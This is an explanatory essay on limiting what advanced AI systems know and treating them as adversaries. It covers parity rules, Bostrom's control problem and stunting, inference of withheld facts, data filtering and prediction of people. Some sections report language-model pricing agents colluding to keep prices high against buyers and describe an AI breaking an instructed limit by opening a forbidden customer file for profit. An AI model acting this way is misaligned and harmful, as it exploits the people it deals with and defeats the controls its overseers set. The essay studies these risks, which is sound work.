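# Treating Advanced AI as an Adversary: When Limits on What an AI Knows Can Be Trusted

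## What does it mean to treat an AI as an adversary and to restrict what it knows?

An information restriction is a rule or technical limit on what an AI system may observe, learn from in training, remember or use. Many are ordinary, such as a company keeping its payroll files out of reach of its customer-service chatbot. Some writers on AI safety suggest that if a system is much better than people at calculation, planning or persuasion, people may be able to live with it by limiting the facts it has to work with. The parity rule, a simple form of this idea, allows the AI to know no more than the relevant humans know.

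People who limit what an AI knows often also treat it as an adversary, which means planning as if it will choose whatever is worst for them. They can do this without claiming anything about its motives. A bank builds its vault to withstand burglars without believing that its customers are burglars, and a person can plan for a hostile AI while thinking that this one is probably harmless.

### A sale with one hidden number

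The AI's owner is the person or organisation that runs it and whose interests it should serve (economists say "principal"). The counterpart is the human on the other side of the dealing, such as a buyer or a job applicant. In some settings the person who matters is instead an overseer, whose job is to approve, correct or stop the AI. An overseer mostly worries that the AI is failing to do what its owner wants, but a counterpart may have reason to worry when the AI is doing what its owner wants.

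Suppose an AI sells a machine that costs its owner nothing. It names one price, which the buyer can take or leave. The buyer values the machine at either 60 or 100, with equal probability. She knows which, and buys whenever the price is no higher than her value.

If the AI does not know how much each buyer values the machine, its best price is 60, which every buyer accepts, so the owner earns 60. At a price of 100, only half the buyers accept, so the owner earns 50 on average. Any price in between also sells to only half the buyers and earns less per sale. At 60, a buyer who values the machine at 60 gains nothing and one who values it at 100 gains 40, so the average gain is 20. If the AI does know, it charges each buyer her full value, so the owner earns 80 on average and the buyer gains nothing.

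| What the AI does | Owner's average profit | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know the value, charges 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Does not know the value, charges 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Knows the value, charges 60 or 100 to match | 80 | 0 |

Profit and gain add up to 80 in both the first row and the last, so the AI's knowledge only moves 20 from the buyer to the owner. But this result depends on the numbers. If the higher value were 140, a seller who didn't know the buyer's value would earn more by charging 140 (70 on average, against 60). Buyers at the lower value would then go without, and no buyer would benefit from the limit on the seller's knowledge.

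This sale illustrates most of the vocabulary of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The buyer's value is private information because it affects the outcome and only she knows it. A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) uses the standard definition, in which a strategy *b* is a best response to the other player's strategy *s* if *u*(*b*, *s*) is at least as large as *u*(*b*′, *s*) for every alternative *b*′, where *u* is the player's expected payoff. If the buyer keeps her value to herself, the seller's best response is a price of 60.

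In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in chess. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent who does the best for himself therefore also does the worst for you, so it is accurate to treat a competent opponent as an adversary. In a general-sum game, both sides can gain or both can lose. The sale is general-sum because a trade leaves the pair better off than no trade. The worst a seller could do to the buyer is refuse to sell or name an absurd price, and she would then gain 0. If the seller simply wants money, she gains 20 when the seller doesn't know her value and 0 when the seller does. Only her private information keeps an ordinary profit-seeking seller from leaving her as badly off as an enemy would.

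Private information can also spoil a trade. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe the economist George Akerlof's used-car market, in which the seller knows the car's condition and the buyer does not. Because the buyer cannot trust the seller's word, they may turn down even a good car. If the seller knew no more than the buyer, the buyer would have no reason for this suspicion, and the two could trade at the price of an average car, as long as the buyer valued such a car more than the seller did. A parity rule on an AI car dealer might therefore help the dealer's owner as well as the customer. But the customer would have to believe in the rule, and that requires commitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an action in a way that others can see and rely on. Hammond and colleagues add that going back on a commitment must be impossible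 or carry a penalty.

### Three different adversaries

An AI may be an adversary because it has goals of its own. Economists have long studied the human version as the principal-agent problem. John Danaher, who summarised the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), gives the example of hiring someone to find a house and negotiate for it on your behalf. The agent wants his fee and does not have to live in the house, and you cannot tell how many houses he really looked at. The problem arises because his interests differ from yours and he knows things that you do not. Bostrom saw two such problems in building a very capable AI. The familiar one is between the project's backers and its engineers. The other, which he called the control problem, is between the engineers and the AI. Training an AI to want the right things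 addresses the difference in interests, while a parity rule addresses only the difference in knowledge.

The AI in the sale can cost the buyer 20 without malfunctioning or having goals of its own. It can do so by serving its owner faithfully, because the owner's interests happen to oppose the buyer's. Making the AI more loyal to its owner would not help the buyer. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning AI agents with different people is not enough to prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. Much of the writing about dangerous AI concerns AI with its own goals, and readers can easily apply its remedies to a faithful AI without noticing that they no longer work. For example, an off-switch controlled by the owner does not help a buyer who is losing to the owner.

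Finally, a third party may make the AI act on its behalf while the AI still appears to work for its owner. Hammond and colleagues list vulnerable AI agents among the security risks of multi-agent systems. The owner and the counterpart can lose together, for instance if a rival firm obtains the seller's customer records through the AI. Restricting information helps because an AI that never held the records cannot pass them on. Parity with a human matters little for this purpose, and the less the AI holds beyond what its task requires, the better.

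### Two versions of the parity rule

"No more than the relevant humans know" leaves open which humans are relevant, and two answers give two different rules.

In the safety version, the AI knows no more than its overseer. The overseer has to judge what the AI proposes, and she judges badly if the flaw in a plan depends on a fact that only the AI knows. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind research agenda, addresses the same gap by considering what the overseers know. According to the agenda, it would be enough to rule out misalignment if the overseers knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and always endorsed outputs correctly. "Knew" here covers all the information contained in the system, including what the AI could not explain if asked. That broad meaning also makes sense for the rule that the AI knows no more than its overseer.

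One can close the gap in knowledge by informing the overseer or by withholding information from the AI, and the parity rule does the second. Either way the other condition remains, since an overseer who has all the facts can still approve a bad plan. Accidents also remain possible, such as the agenda's example of a newly designed compound with destructive properties that the AI did not know about. Keeping the AI as ignorant as its overseer does not prevent harms that neither foresees, and it may leave the AI unable to warn of a harm it could otherwise have foreseen.

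In the fairness version, the AI knows no more than a human in the same role would. If a person would otherwise be selling the machine, the AI gets what that person would have, perhaps the buyer's questions and whatever she lets slip, but not a file on her past purchases. The rule protects the counterpart, who does not have to judge the AI's work.

The safety and fairness versions can treat the same fact differently. Suppose the owner has bought data on the buyer and the overseer at head office has read it. The safety version allows the AI to know it because the overseer does, but the fairness version forbids it because an ordinary salesperson would not have it. If the buyer then mentions that her old machine broke this morning, the fairness version allows the AI to use this, but a strict safety version forbids it until somebody tells head office. An owner who announces that "the AI knows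 only what humans know" therefore leaves it unclear which facts the AI may use.

"Know" can also be read more or less strictly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the claims that developers make in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. One is a "knowledge-limited" claim, for example that a system "cannot retrieve or deduce information outside the approved knowledge base". The word "deduce" makes this far more demanding than locking a database. The paper treats a locked database as an "access-limited" claim, which depends on controls that designers build around a model, whereas a knowledge-limited claim is about the model itself. A company can show an auditor its access controls, but it is much less clear how it could show that a model cannot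 work something out. Lee and colleagues say that claims of this family call for inspection of the mechanism or for testing by people who try to break it.

### What one can withhold

The most direct restriction is on what the AI observes while it works. For example, the seller might get no purchase history, or might read only text and never see the buyer's face. The next most direct is on training data, where developers can leave out whole subjects. This limit is hard to add after training, and hard to make exact, because facts about one subject turn up in material about another.

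Data about the counterpart needs separate treatment because it can arrive by either route and because it is unclear which parts of it are dangerous. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) separates people's preferences, their policy (how they in fact behave) and their irrationalities. On this account, other things being equal, an AI that is still in development or under constraint is safest if it knows as much as possible about people's preferences and as little as possible about their policy and irrationalities. Manipulating people requires knowing how they react, and the worst case is an AI that knows only their irrationalities. The paper concedes that preferences also reveal a good deal about behaviour.

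That ranking suits an AI whose danger lies in manipulating people or throwing off its constraints, but it does not suit the sale. The number that costs the buyer her 20 is a preference, which is what the AI should know best under that ranking. So it matters whom the AI works for, because its knowledge of what you want is useful if it serves you and costs you money if it is selling to you.

Memory is the last item. An AI that learns on Monday that a buyer would pay 100 can use that on Friday unless something makes it forget. Hammond and colleagues point out that people and organisations cannot reliably forget at will, whereas an AI could credibly commit to erasing private information that someone reveals to it. The buyer could speak freely on Monday if she had good reason to believe the AI would erase what she said.

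### Where the idea comes from

These proposals grew out of the idea of a confined AI that can do little besides answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied this "Oracle AI" in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and found that even such a narrow design presents considerable challenges. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, rates these systems as strictly safer than general AIs but not particularly safe, since the people asking questions can still fall for traps and social engineering or come to depend on the answers. Unlike the parity rule, which limits what an AI can know, the oracle design mainly limits what it can do.

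Bostrom's book discusses limits on what an AI knows as part of "stunting", which means deliberately hampering an AI by running it on slow hardware, cutting its memory, or limiting the data it can process. As Danaher summarizes Bostrom's dilemma, an AI stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, but one stunted too little may overcome its handicap. One form of stunting is to give the AI only a narrow set of facts, such as facts about peptide chemistry. Bostrom doubted this too, because the dataset may imply facts that nobody noticed in it or bear on other fields in ways that people do not understand, and a sufficiently intelligent system may get a long way by reasoning alone. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, adds that stunting and similar methods seem to stall a very capable AI without offering a way to use it fully, so it could be overtaken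 by an AI whose makers were less careful.

The parity rule sets a definite benchmark for how much an AI may know, but nothing guarantees that this benchmark falls at the safe point between useless and uncontrollable in Bostrom's dilemma. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) had already proposed a benchmark of this type, capping an AI's computing power and memory so that its abilities would not exceed those of humans by several orders of magnitude. That proposal limits capacity, whereas a parity rule limits only knowledge. An AI under the parity rule would have a human's facts but possibly a much greater ability to combine them.

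### Three ways for the rule to fail

The AI may work out information that nobody gave it. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses an algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because the algorithm is blind to race, yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. Other facts in an application, such as an address, can serve as a proxy for race. Similarly, the seller might estimate the buyer's value from her questions.

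The AI may also break the limit. This matters most when the limit is an instruction, so the AI can open the buyer's file but has been told not to. It could break the limit without bad intentions, because an AI that its owner has trained hard for profit has a reason to open the file even if it is loyal to the owner.

The owner also might not follow the rule. He wrote it, he can usually suspend it, and in the sale he earns an average of 20 more per machine by doing so. A buyer who is quoted 100 cannot tell whether the AI looked her up or the owner just thinks the machine will sell for that much.

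## Does an AI that knows only what humans know lose its advantage?

A parity rule limits which facts reach an AI but not what it works out from them. Both players in a chess game see the whole board, yet a strong player beats a weak one almost every time because she sees consequences of the position that he misses. If an AI's advantage over people comes from seeing such consequences, the rule will not remove it. The rule does remove an advantage that comes from a file people never see, unless the AI can rebuild the file's contents from what it may still read.

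### Guessing the buyer's value

Suppose the owner of the selling AI follows the parity rule and locks the buyer's file. The AI still reads her messages, as a human salesperson would, and guesses from her questions whether she values the machine at 60 or 100. Let *q* be the probability that the guess is right, whichever value she has. At *q* = 0.5 the guess is no better than a coin toss, and at *q* = 1 it is as good as the file.

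The two values are equally common, so after a "high" guess the chance that she values the machine at 100 is *q*. A price of 100 then earns 100*q* on average and a price of 60 earns 60 for certain, so the AI does better with 100 once *q* exceeds 0.6. After a "low" guess, a price of 100 would earn only 100(1 − *q*), which is less than 60, and the AI charges 60. Each guess comes up half the time, so the owner's average profit is

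½ × 100*q* + ½ × 60 = 50*q* + 30.

The buyer gains only if she values the machine at 100 and the AI guesses low. She then pays 60 and is 40 better off. This happens with probability ½(1 − *q*), so her average gain is 20(1 − *q*).

| Accuracy of the guess | Owner's average profit | Buyer's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or less (the AI ignores the guess) | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 6 | 71 |
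| 0.8 | 70 | 4 | 74 |
| 0.9 | 75 | 2 | 77 |
| 1 (as good as the file) | 80 | 0 | 80 |

At *q* = 0.8 the buyer keeps only 4 of her 20, although nobody has broken a rule. The owner gains 10 of the 16 she loses. The other 6 goes to no one, because one time in ten the AI quotes 100 to a buyer who values the machine at 60, and she doesn't buy it.

Her loss also jumps at a threshold instead of growing smoothly with the accuracy of the guess. As *q* passes 0.6, her average gain drops from 20 to 8 while the owner's profit is still about 60. An AI with an accuracy of 0.62 earns its owner 1 more than an AI that ignores its guesses, and it leaves the buyer more than 12 worse off. The threshold is the lower value divided by the higher one (60/100), so the more buyers differ in what they would pay, the less accurate a guess has to be to hurt them.

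### Opponents who see the same cards

Poker programs cleanly test skill without extra information, because a program sees its own cards, the shared cards and the bets, as a person in that seat would. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals. It won by an average of 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the forced bet that sets the stakes), a very large margin at that level. In 2019 their next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables.

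These programs learned mainly by playing against themselves. On a strict reading of the parity rule, what they learned that way is knowledge that their opponents lacked. But nobody could have withheld it, because the programs worked it out from the rules of poker with a great deal of computation.

In StarCraft, a real-time war game, how a player perceives the game also matters. In January 2019 the AI company DeepMind announced that its AlphaStar agents had beaten two professionals, winning all ten games. Those agents could take in every visible part of the map at once, whereas a person has to move a camera around it. A version restricted to a camera view lost a live game to one of the same professionals. Later that year, DeepMind presented agents trained with a camera view and a cap on their rate of actions, and they ranked above 99.8 percent of players on the game's official ladder. The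 restriction weakened the agents at first, but with more training they became stronger than nearly all human players. It isn't clear that they recovered all the strength they had lost, because the ladder is an easier test than a match against professionals.

Both games are zero-sum and have fixed rules, and a program can practise them millions of times at no risk. A seller can't do that with real customers, so an AI's advantage in the sale depends more on how much it can tell about a stranger.

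### What ordinary writing gives away

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could infer personal details from text that did not state them. According to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, the researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles and labelled them by hand with eight attributes, including age, occupation, location and income. They then gave the models each person's comments. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, got 84.6 percent of the attributes right with its first guess.

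That figure can't be used directly as *q* in the formula for the sale, because willingness to pay was not one of the eight attributes and a Reddit history is longer than a few messages to a shop. But income is a fair clue to willingness to pay, and 2023 models are weak by current standards. Staab and colleagues also found that neither anonymising the text nor the models' safety training was an effective defence at the time.

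According to the survey, people can make the same inferences, only more slowly. This is a problem for the fairness version of the parity rule, which allows an AI the information a human in the same role would have. A salesperson could in principle spend an hour studying each customer's phrasing, but none does. The AI can do this for every customer, yet a rule based only on the facts available to the seller treats the two as equals.

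The permitted material has grown since 2023 because companies now deploy AI agents that keep a memory and learn from their work. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a study of security and privacy in one AI system, reviews research in which other teams recovered private information from an agent's memory and examined how the skills an agent learns can retain sensitive details of earlier dealings. This weakens the hope that an AI could credibly forget what a buyer told it. Even if the AI deletes their conversation, a selling technique it learned from that conversation may retain part of what she said.

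### High prices without any data on buyers

Sellers can also profit at buyers' expense without learning anything about them, if they stop competing with each other. Economists call this collusion when the sellers agree to it, and have long worried that pricing software might produce the same result without an agreement. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three co-authors showed that this could happen with Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns by trial and error which action works best in each situation. Their programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, but only after very long training, and competitors could easily have exploited them.

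Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, removed the need for training by using language models. Two firms sell similar products for 300 rounds, and a separate copy of the model sets each firm's price. After every round, each copy sees both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. It doesn't see the formula that determines demand, can't communicate with the other copy except through prices, and doesn't know that its competitor is a machine. Its instructions are to maximize long-run profit, with no suggestion of colluding. Any shopkeeper who can see a competitor's prices has the same information.

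In runs from the winter of 2023–24, GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level, at which each firm's price is a best response to the other's. Under one wording of the instructions, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. Under another, which mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. The model already had this information without being told. When Fish and colleagues asked whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more, it answered yes 20 times out of 20 under both wordings. The wording changed how the model used the fact, and this alone changed the prices that buyers paid.

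When a rival cut its price, the models lowered theirs for several rounds, which makes undercutting unattractive. Some of the plans they wrote between rounds warned against price wars. To test whether these warnings affected prices, the researchers reset the game to an earlier round and replaced the model's plan with such a warning. The next price rose by about 5 percent of the monopolist's markup over cost.

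In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the more profitable wording. With a production cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. The model charged 1.79 on average, about seven tenths of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and its profit was a little under halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Other market designs have produced similar behaviour. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models that chose how much to sell of several goods divided the market between them. All of these markets are simple simulations, and Fish and colleagues say that theirs leaves out many real-world complexities.

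A parity rule would remove nothing here, because competitors' prices are public. Hiding them from the AI would leave it knowing less than a human in the same job. Fish and colleagues also describe a similar finding by Han, Huffman and Liu about human managers. Managers with high cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with lower skills preferred to undercut and overestimated how much it would earn them. If that holds for AI, better reasoning from the same public prices would tend to favour sellers over buyers.

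### Leaving facts out of training

In the cases so far, the AI has drawn its conclusions from what it reads while working. A developer can also try to keep the AI from learning a fact by removing it from the training data, but the AI may still infer it from the data that remains.

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers further trained language models on data that implied a fact without stating it. In one of five tasks, the data was a set of distances between known cities and one city under a code name. No single distance identifies the city, but after training the model could name it as Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any reasoning. In some cases this worked even though the model failed when given the same examples in a prompt. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated facts, and GPT-4 was better at it than GPT-3.5.

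*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models have a related ability to explain examples of behaviour using facts from earlier in their training. It also cites work showing that models can describe behaviour they were trained to show, although no text in that training described it.

These results concern data that researchers built to imply one hidden fact. Researchers working on dangerous knowledge have tested the opposite case by trying to remove every trace of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. A first filter set aside any document with two or more suspicious terms, which was about 8 percent of the main training data. In some versions, a second filter, a small language model, reviewed part of what the first had set aside and let harmless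 documents back in.

The filtering worked well for its intended purpose. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that required judging each answer separately, and their other abilities showed no loss. They still lacked the knowledge after researchers trained them on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject (a token is a word or part of a word), about ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about this last result because a determined person could train the models for longer.

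The standard test could make a model that knew nothing about biology appear to know a good deal. Each question had four options, so guessing should score 25 percent, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

The filtered models could still use the facts when somebody supplied them. The researchers had another AI write a question about each of 1,000 scientific abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract. So the filtering had removed the knowledge but left the ability to reason with it, and a model with a search tool could get much of the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues see this as useful because a company could open a restricted database to trusted users and keep it closed to everyone else.

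Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, found a weaker effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, and report that accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33 percent relative to random guessing. An unofficial summary of their post gives the scores as 33.7 percent before filtering and 30.8 percent after. If guessing scores 25 percent, the model's lead over chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, so about two-thirds of it remained.

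In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This removed more of the target knowledge than document filtering did, for the same damage to other abilities. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size they trained, the filtered model did about as well on medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, but the researchers warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few samples that the filter misses or from a handful of examples in a conversation.

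Filtering works by leaving a model too few hints to work out what was removed, and the hint experiments suggest that more capable models need fewer. The filtering results with public details come from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose developers say little about what they filter. OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), mentions filtering for "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told the magazine that such companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training.

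O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. This hypothesis fits their results and those of other teams who filtered toxic text with mixed success. If it is right, no filter can remove the seller's most useful skills. Examples of how people bargain, and of how they write when they badly want something, are spread across novels, forums and emails, and removing them would mean removing most of what people have written about each other.

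### How little data is enough?

The 2008 story *That Alien Message*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that a sufficiently intelligent system would need hardly any data. In the story, humans have an average IQ of 140. One night the stars begin to flicker once a second, and over about six weeks the flickers spell out 4,194,304 bits, which form a single image from another universe. A second image comes ten years later. Humans spend decades studying the images and work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. Later they infer a good deal about the senders' psychology, conclude that the senders are not very bright, and eventually outwit them. The final stage takes three days for the senders, who run far slower than the humans.

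The humans represent the AI, and the senders represent us. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently, and he says that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what an AI can infer from data. One bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, by probability, and a bit with no correlation to some quantity can't tell you anything about it. But he argues that this limit is far beyond anything people achieve. In the sale, for example, the buyer's value is one of two equally likely numbers, so it takes exactly one bit to determine. A guess of accuracy *q* supplies 1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) bits. This is about 0.03 bits at *q* = 0.6, where the AI starts to act on its guesses, and 0.28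 bits at *q* = 0.8. A message of 300 characters takes up 2,400 bits in a computer's memory, and the buyer can still lose most of her gain even if nearly all of those bits are irrelevant to her value.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied in 2023 that the claim about the apple is wrong or at least misleading. A superintelligence would learn a lot from the first few frames, but after twenty frames of steady acceleration the next one adds almost nothing. Something similar happens in Yudkowsky's own story, where the fourth image adds little and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

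titotal's more important argument is that the frames don't contain the evidence in question. Newton's theory holds that all masses attract each other, yet two apples falling side by side show no visible pull. The force between two apples half a metre apart is a few trillionths of a newton, and a light breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. The video also fits a camera on an accelerating spaceship, or ground that simply pulls on things. Nothing in it favours general relativity over Newton, because people needed precise astronomical measurements to tell the two apart. Finally, titotal reveals that the apple and the grass in the post's own pictures are computer graphics, and that neither theory of gravity was in the software that made them.

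Part of this dispute is about what Yudkowsky claimed. He wrote that general relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", but titotal argues against the claim that a system would give it a decently high probability. Thinking of a theory is much easier than having grounds to act on it. A defender of Yudkowsky can add that the equations are short, so a system might well think of them if the universe is simple enough. But the system must also explain the camera, the apple and the planet out of frame, and a theory that requires an enormous unseen planet looks worse than one that doesn't.

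The two arguments apply to different kinds of facts. Yudkowsky's is strongest for general regularities, such as laws of nature or the way minds like ours tend to work, because these are compact and leave traces in almost any data. Withholding them from a very capable AI would probably only delay its discovery of them. titotal's is strongest where the available data look the same whichever answer is true. If someone picks a random combination for a safe and leaves no trace of it in her emails, no amount of intelligence will find it there. Laboratory results that depend on messy biological detail are more like the safe combination than the laws of physics, which may be why filtering worked as well as it did on biology.

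The buyer's value falls in between. It is a fact about one person on one day that can't be deduced from any law, but it influences what she asks and how soon she replies. If she replies to every offer in the same three words, the AI can do little better than someone guessing the combination. titotal also grants that no real AI would be as cut off as the one with two frames, and that the right observations make deductions possible. An AI seller can make those observations itself. If it talks to thousands of buyers, it can quote 100 to some and 60 to others who write in a similar way, and see who buys. Each sale improves its next guess, even though the files stay locked.

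## What follows if the AI can predict people, or people can read the AI?

The AI seller guessed at a fact, namely how much the buyer values the machine. An AI might also guess what a person is about to do, and a simple zero-sum game called matching pennies puts a price on such guesses. Two players each lay down a coin at the same moment. If the coins show the same side, player A wins 1 from player B, and if they differ, B wins 1 from A. Suppose a machine plays A and predicts the human's coin correctly with probability *q*. It wins 1 with probability *q* and loses 1 with probability 1 − *q*, so its average winnings per round are

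*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1.

A machine that is right 60 percent of the time wins 0.2 per round, and one that is always right wins 1.

The human can prevent this by tossing her coin instead of choosing a side. Nobody can predict a fair toss more than half the time, so *q* is 0.5 and the machine wins nothing on average, even if it knows she is tossing. She gives up nothing by tossing, because she doesn't care which side lands up.

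People who have to randomise in their heads do it imperfectly, as *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026) notes. It analysed 108 matches of rock-paper-scissors among nine people, with 300 moves in each. A tempting prize makes people much easier to predict. In a 2001 experiment by the economists Goeree and Holt, player A's prizes were in effect 8 if both players chose heads, 2 if both chose tails and 1 for a mismatch, while player B earned 2 for a mismatch and 1 for a match. A should still choose heads exactly half the time, because any other mix lets B gain by favouring one side. But 96 percent of the people in A's position chose heads. If B foresees this and plays tails, A earns 1.04 on average, compared with 1.88 if both players randomise correctly.

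Language models have the same weakness. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave this game to six of them, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and they chose the equivalent of heads in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. When Foster told them to pick an option with a stated probability, none did so reliably until he gave them a random number generator. So a person who has watched a model play may be able to exploit it too.

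The buyer in the sale can't protect herself by flipping a coin. A coin flip would hide her next move, but she needs to hide how much she values the item. If she let the coin decide whether to buy, she would also miss purchases she wants.

### How well do models predict one person?

A digital twin is a language model that imitates a particular person using information about them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions. They then put new questions to both the people and their twins, in 19 studies with 164 measured outcomes. They scored accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the predicted one, as a share of the answer scale. The twins scored 0.748, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Almost nine-tenths of the improvement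 over random answers therefore required no personal data, so a rule withholding that data would not have affected it.

But an average guess can score well on this measure without telling one person from another, which an opponent or a seller needs to do. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers is a more useful measure of that. It was 0.20 with the full set of answers, 0.145 with only 14 demographic facts such as age and income, and 0.08 with no information about the person. For a yes-or-no choice that splits people evenly, and predictions that do the same, the correlation equals 2*q* − 1, the machine's winnings in matching pennies. A correlation of 0.20 would then mean an accuracy of 0.6, the point at which the AI seller starts to act on its guesses. This conversion is rough because many of the outcomes were not yes-or-no choices, but it suggests that this method,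 with a great deal of personal data, is about at the borderline where prediction starts to hurt the buyer.

An earlier study, which built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews, reported much better results. On a standard social survey, the twins matched people's answers 85 percent as well as people matched their own answers later. Peng and colleagues reply that the data are not public, and that the earlier researchers calculated correlations across the questions each person answered, not across people. A twin can do well on that measure by giving the common answer to questions that most people answer in the same way. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested personality questionnaires, reached a similar conclusion. Most models stayed close to population averages, and GPT-4, the clearest exception, did better only in some cases.

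Models trained on records of behaviour do better than this. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) presents Chiron, a model that reached an accuracy of 0.522 on people it had not seen, compared with 0.389 to 0.425 for the other models tested. Its accuracy fell to 0.391 on four subjects left out of its prediction training, but it still beat the other models. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 591 people make 261,551 decisions in 12 tasks, such as gambles and games about sharing money. They then trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's choices in another. The model gave people's actual choices roughly 4 to 9 percent more probability than did Centaur, an earlier model trained on separate experiments. The gain depended on giving the model the right person's history. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), a person's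 history also improved predictions of their beliefs and trades.

Strategic choices are closer to what an adversary would want to know. In *Words or Deeds?* (2026), GPT-5 predicted people's choices in three games from what the players said to each other beforehand. It was more accurate on average than human forecasters, but much less accurate for people who defected (acted against the other player) than for people who cooperated. Together these studies show that models can predict individuals somewhat better than chance, and that more history helps. They don't show how well a company could predict a customer from years of that customer's records.

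### Ismail's impossibility theorem

If a machine may be able to predict people, they might ask to see the machine's strategy in return. Mehmet Ismail, an economist at King's College London, studied both conditions in one model. Ismail (2022), in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, considers one human and one machine that play two-player games in which both can see every earlier move. He makes four assumptions, which carry these names in his 2023 revision:

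- Strategic unpredictability: the machine cannot perfectly predict the human's strategy, because she is free to depart from whatever it predicts.
- Access to the machine's strategy: at any point in any game, the human can see what the machine will do and respond to it.
- Rationality: the human plays a best response to the machine's strategy.
- Superhuman machine: the machine meets the definition of "superhuman" below.

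Ismail's theorem is that these four assumptions cannot all be true, although any three of them can.

Ismail defines "superhuman" by having the human and the machine play each game an equal number of times in each seat, as chess players alternate colors in a match. A player outperforms the other if their expected payoff is higher. A machine is superhuman if it outperforms the human in at least one game, the human outperforms it in none, and in every game it can earn at least what people earn on average when they play each other. He adds the last condition because many games are general-sum. Without it, a machine could count as superhuman by leaving both players with very low payoffs, as long as the human's was slightly lower. In his 2022 draft, he had left it to human experts to judge whether the machine's play was below average.

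### The centipede game

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. The total payoff grows as they go on, but whoever stops gets more than the other player. With 12 moves, the payoffs in Ismail's version are these:

| Who stops, and when | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Player 2, move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Player 1, move 3 | 4 | 3 |
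| Player 2, move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| … | … | … |
| Player 1, move 11 | 12 | 11 |
| Player 2, move 12 | 11 | 14 |
| Nobody | 14 | 13 |

At move 12, player 2 prefers 14 to 13 and stops. Player 1 expects this, so at move 11 she prefers 12 to 11 and stops. The same reasoning applies at every earlier move, so player 1 stops at once with 2. This is the only outcome in which both players choose best responses throughout. But in a review of nearly all published experiments, Krockow, Colman and Pulford found that people stopped, on average, at least 40 percent of the way through games of this type. Stopping at move *n* gives the two players an average of *n* + 0.5, so people earn at least 5.3 on average with 12 moves.

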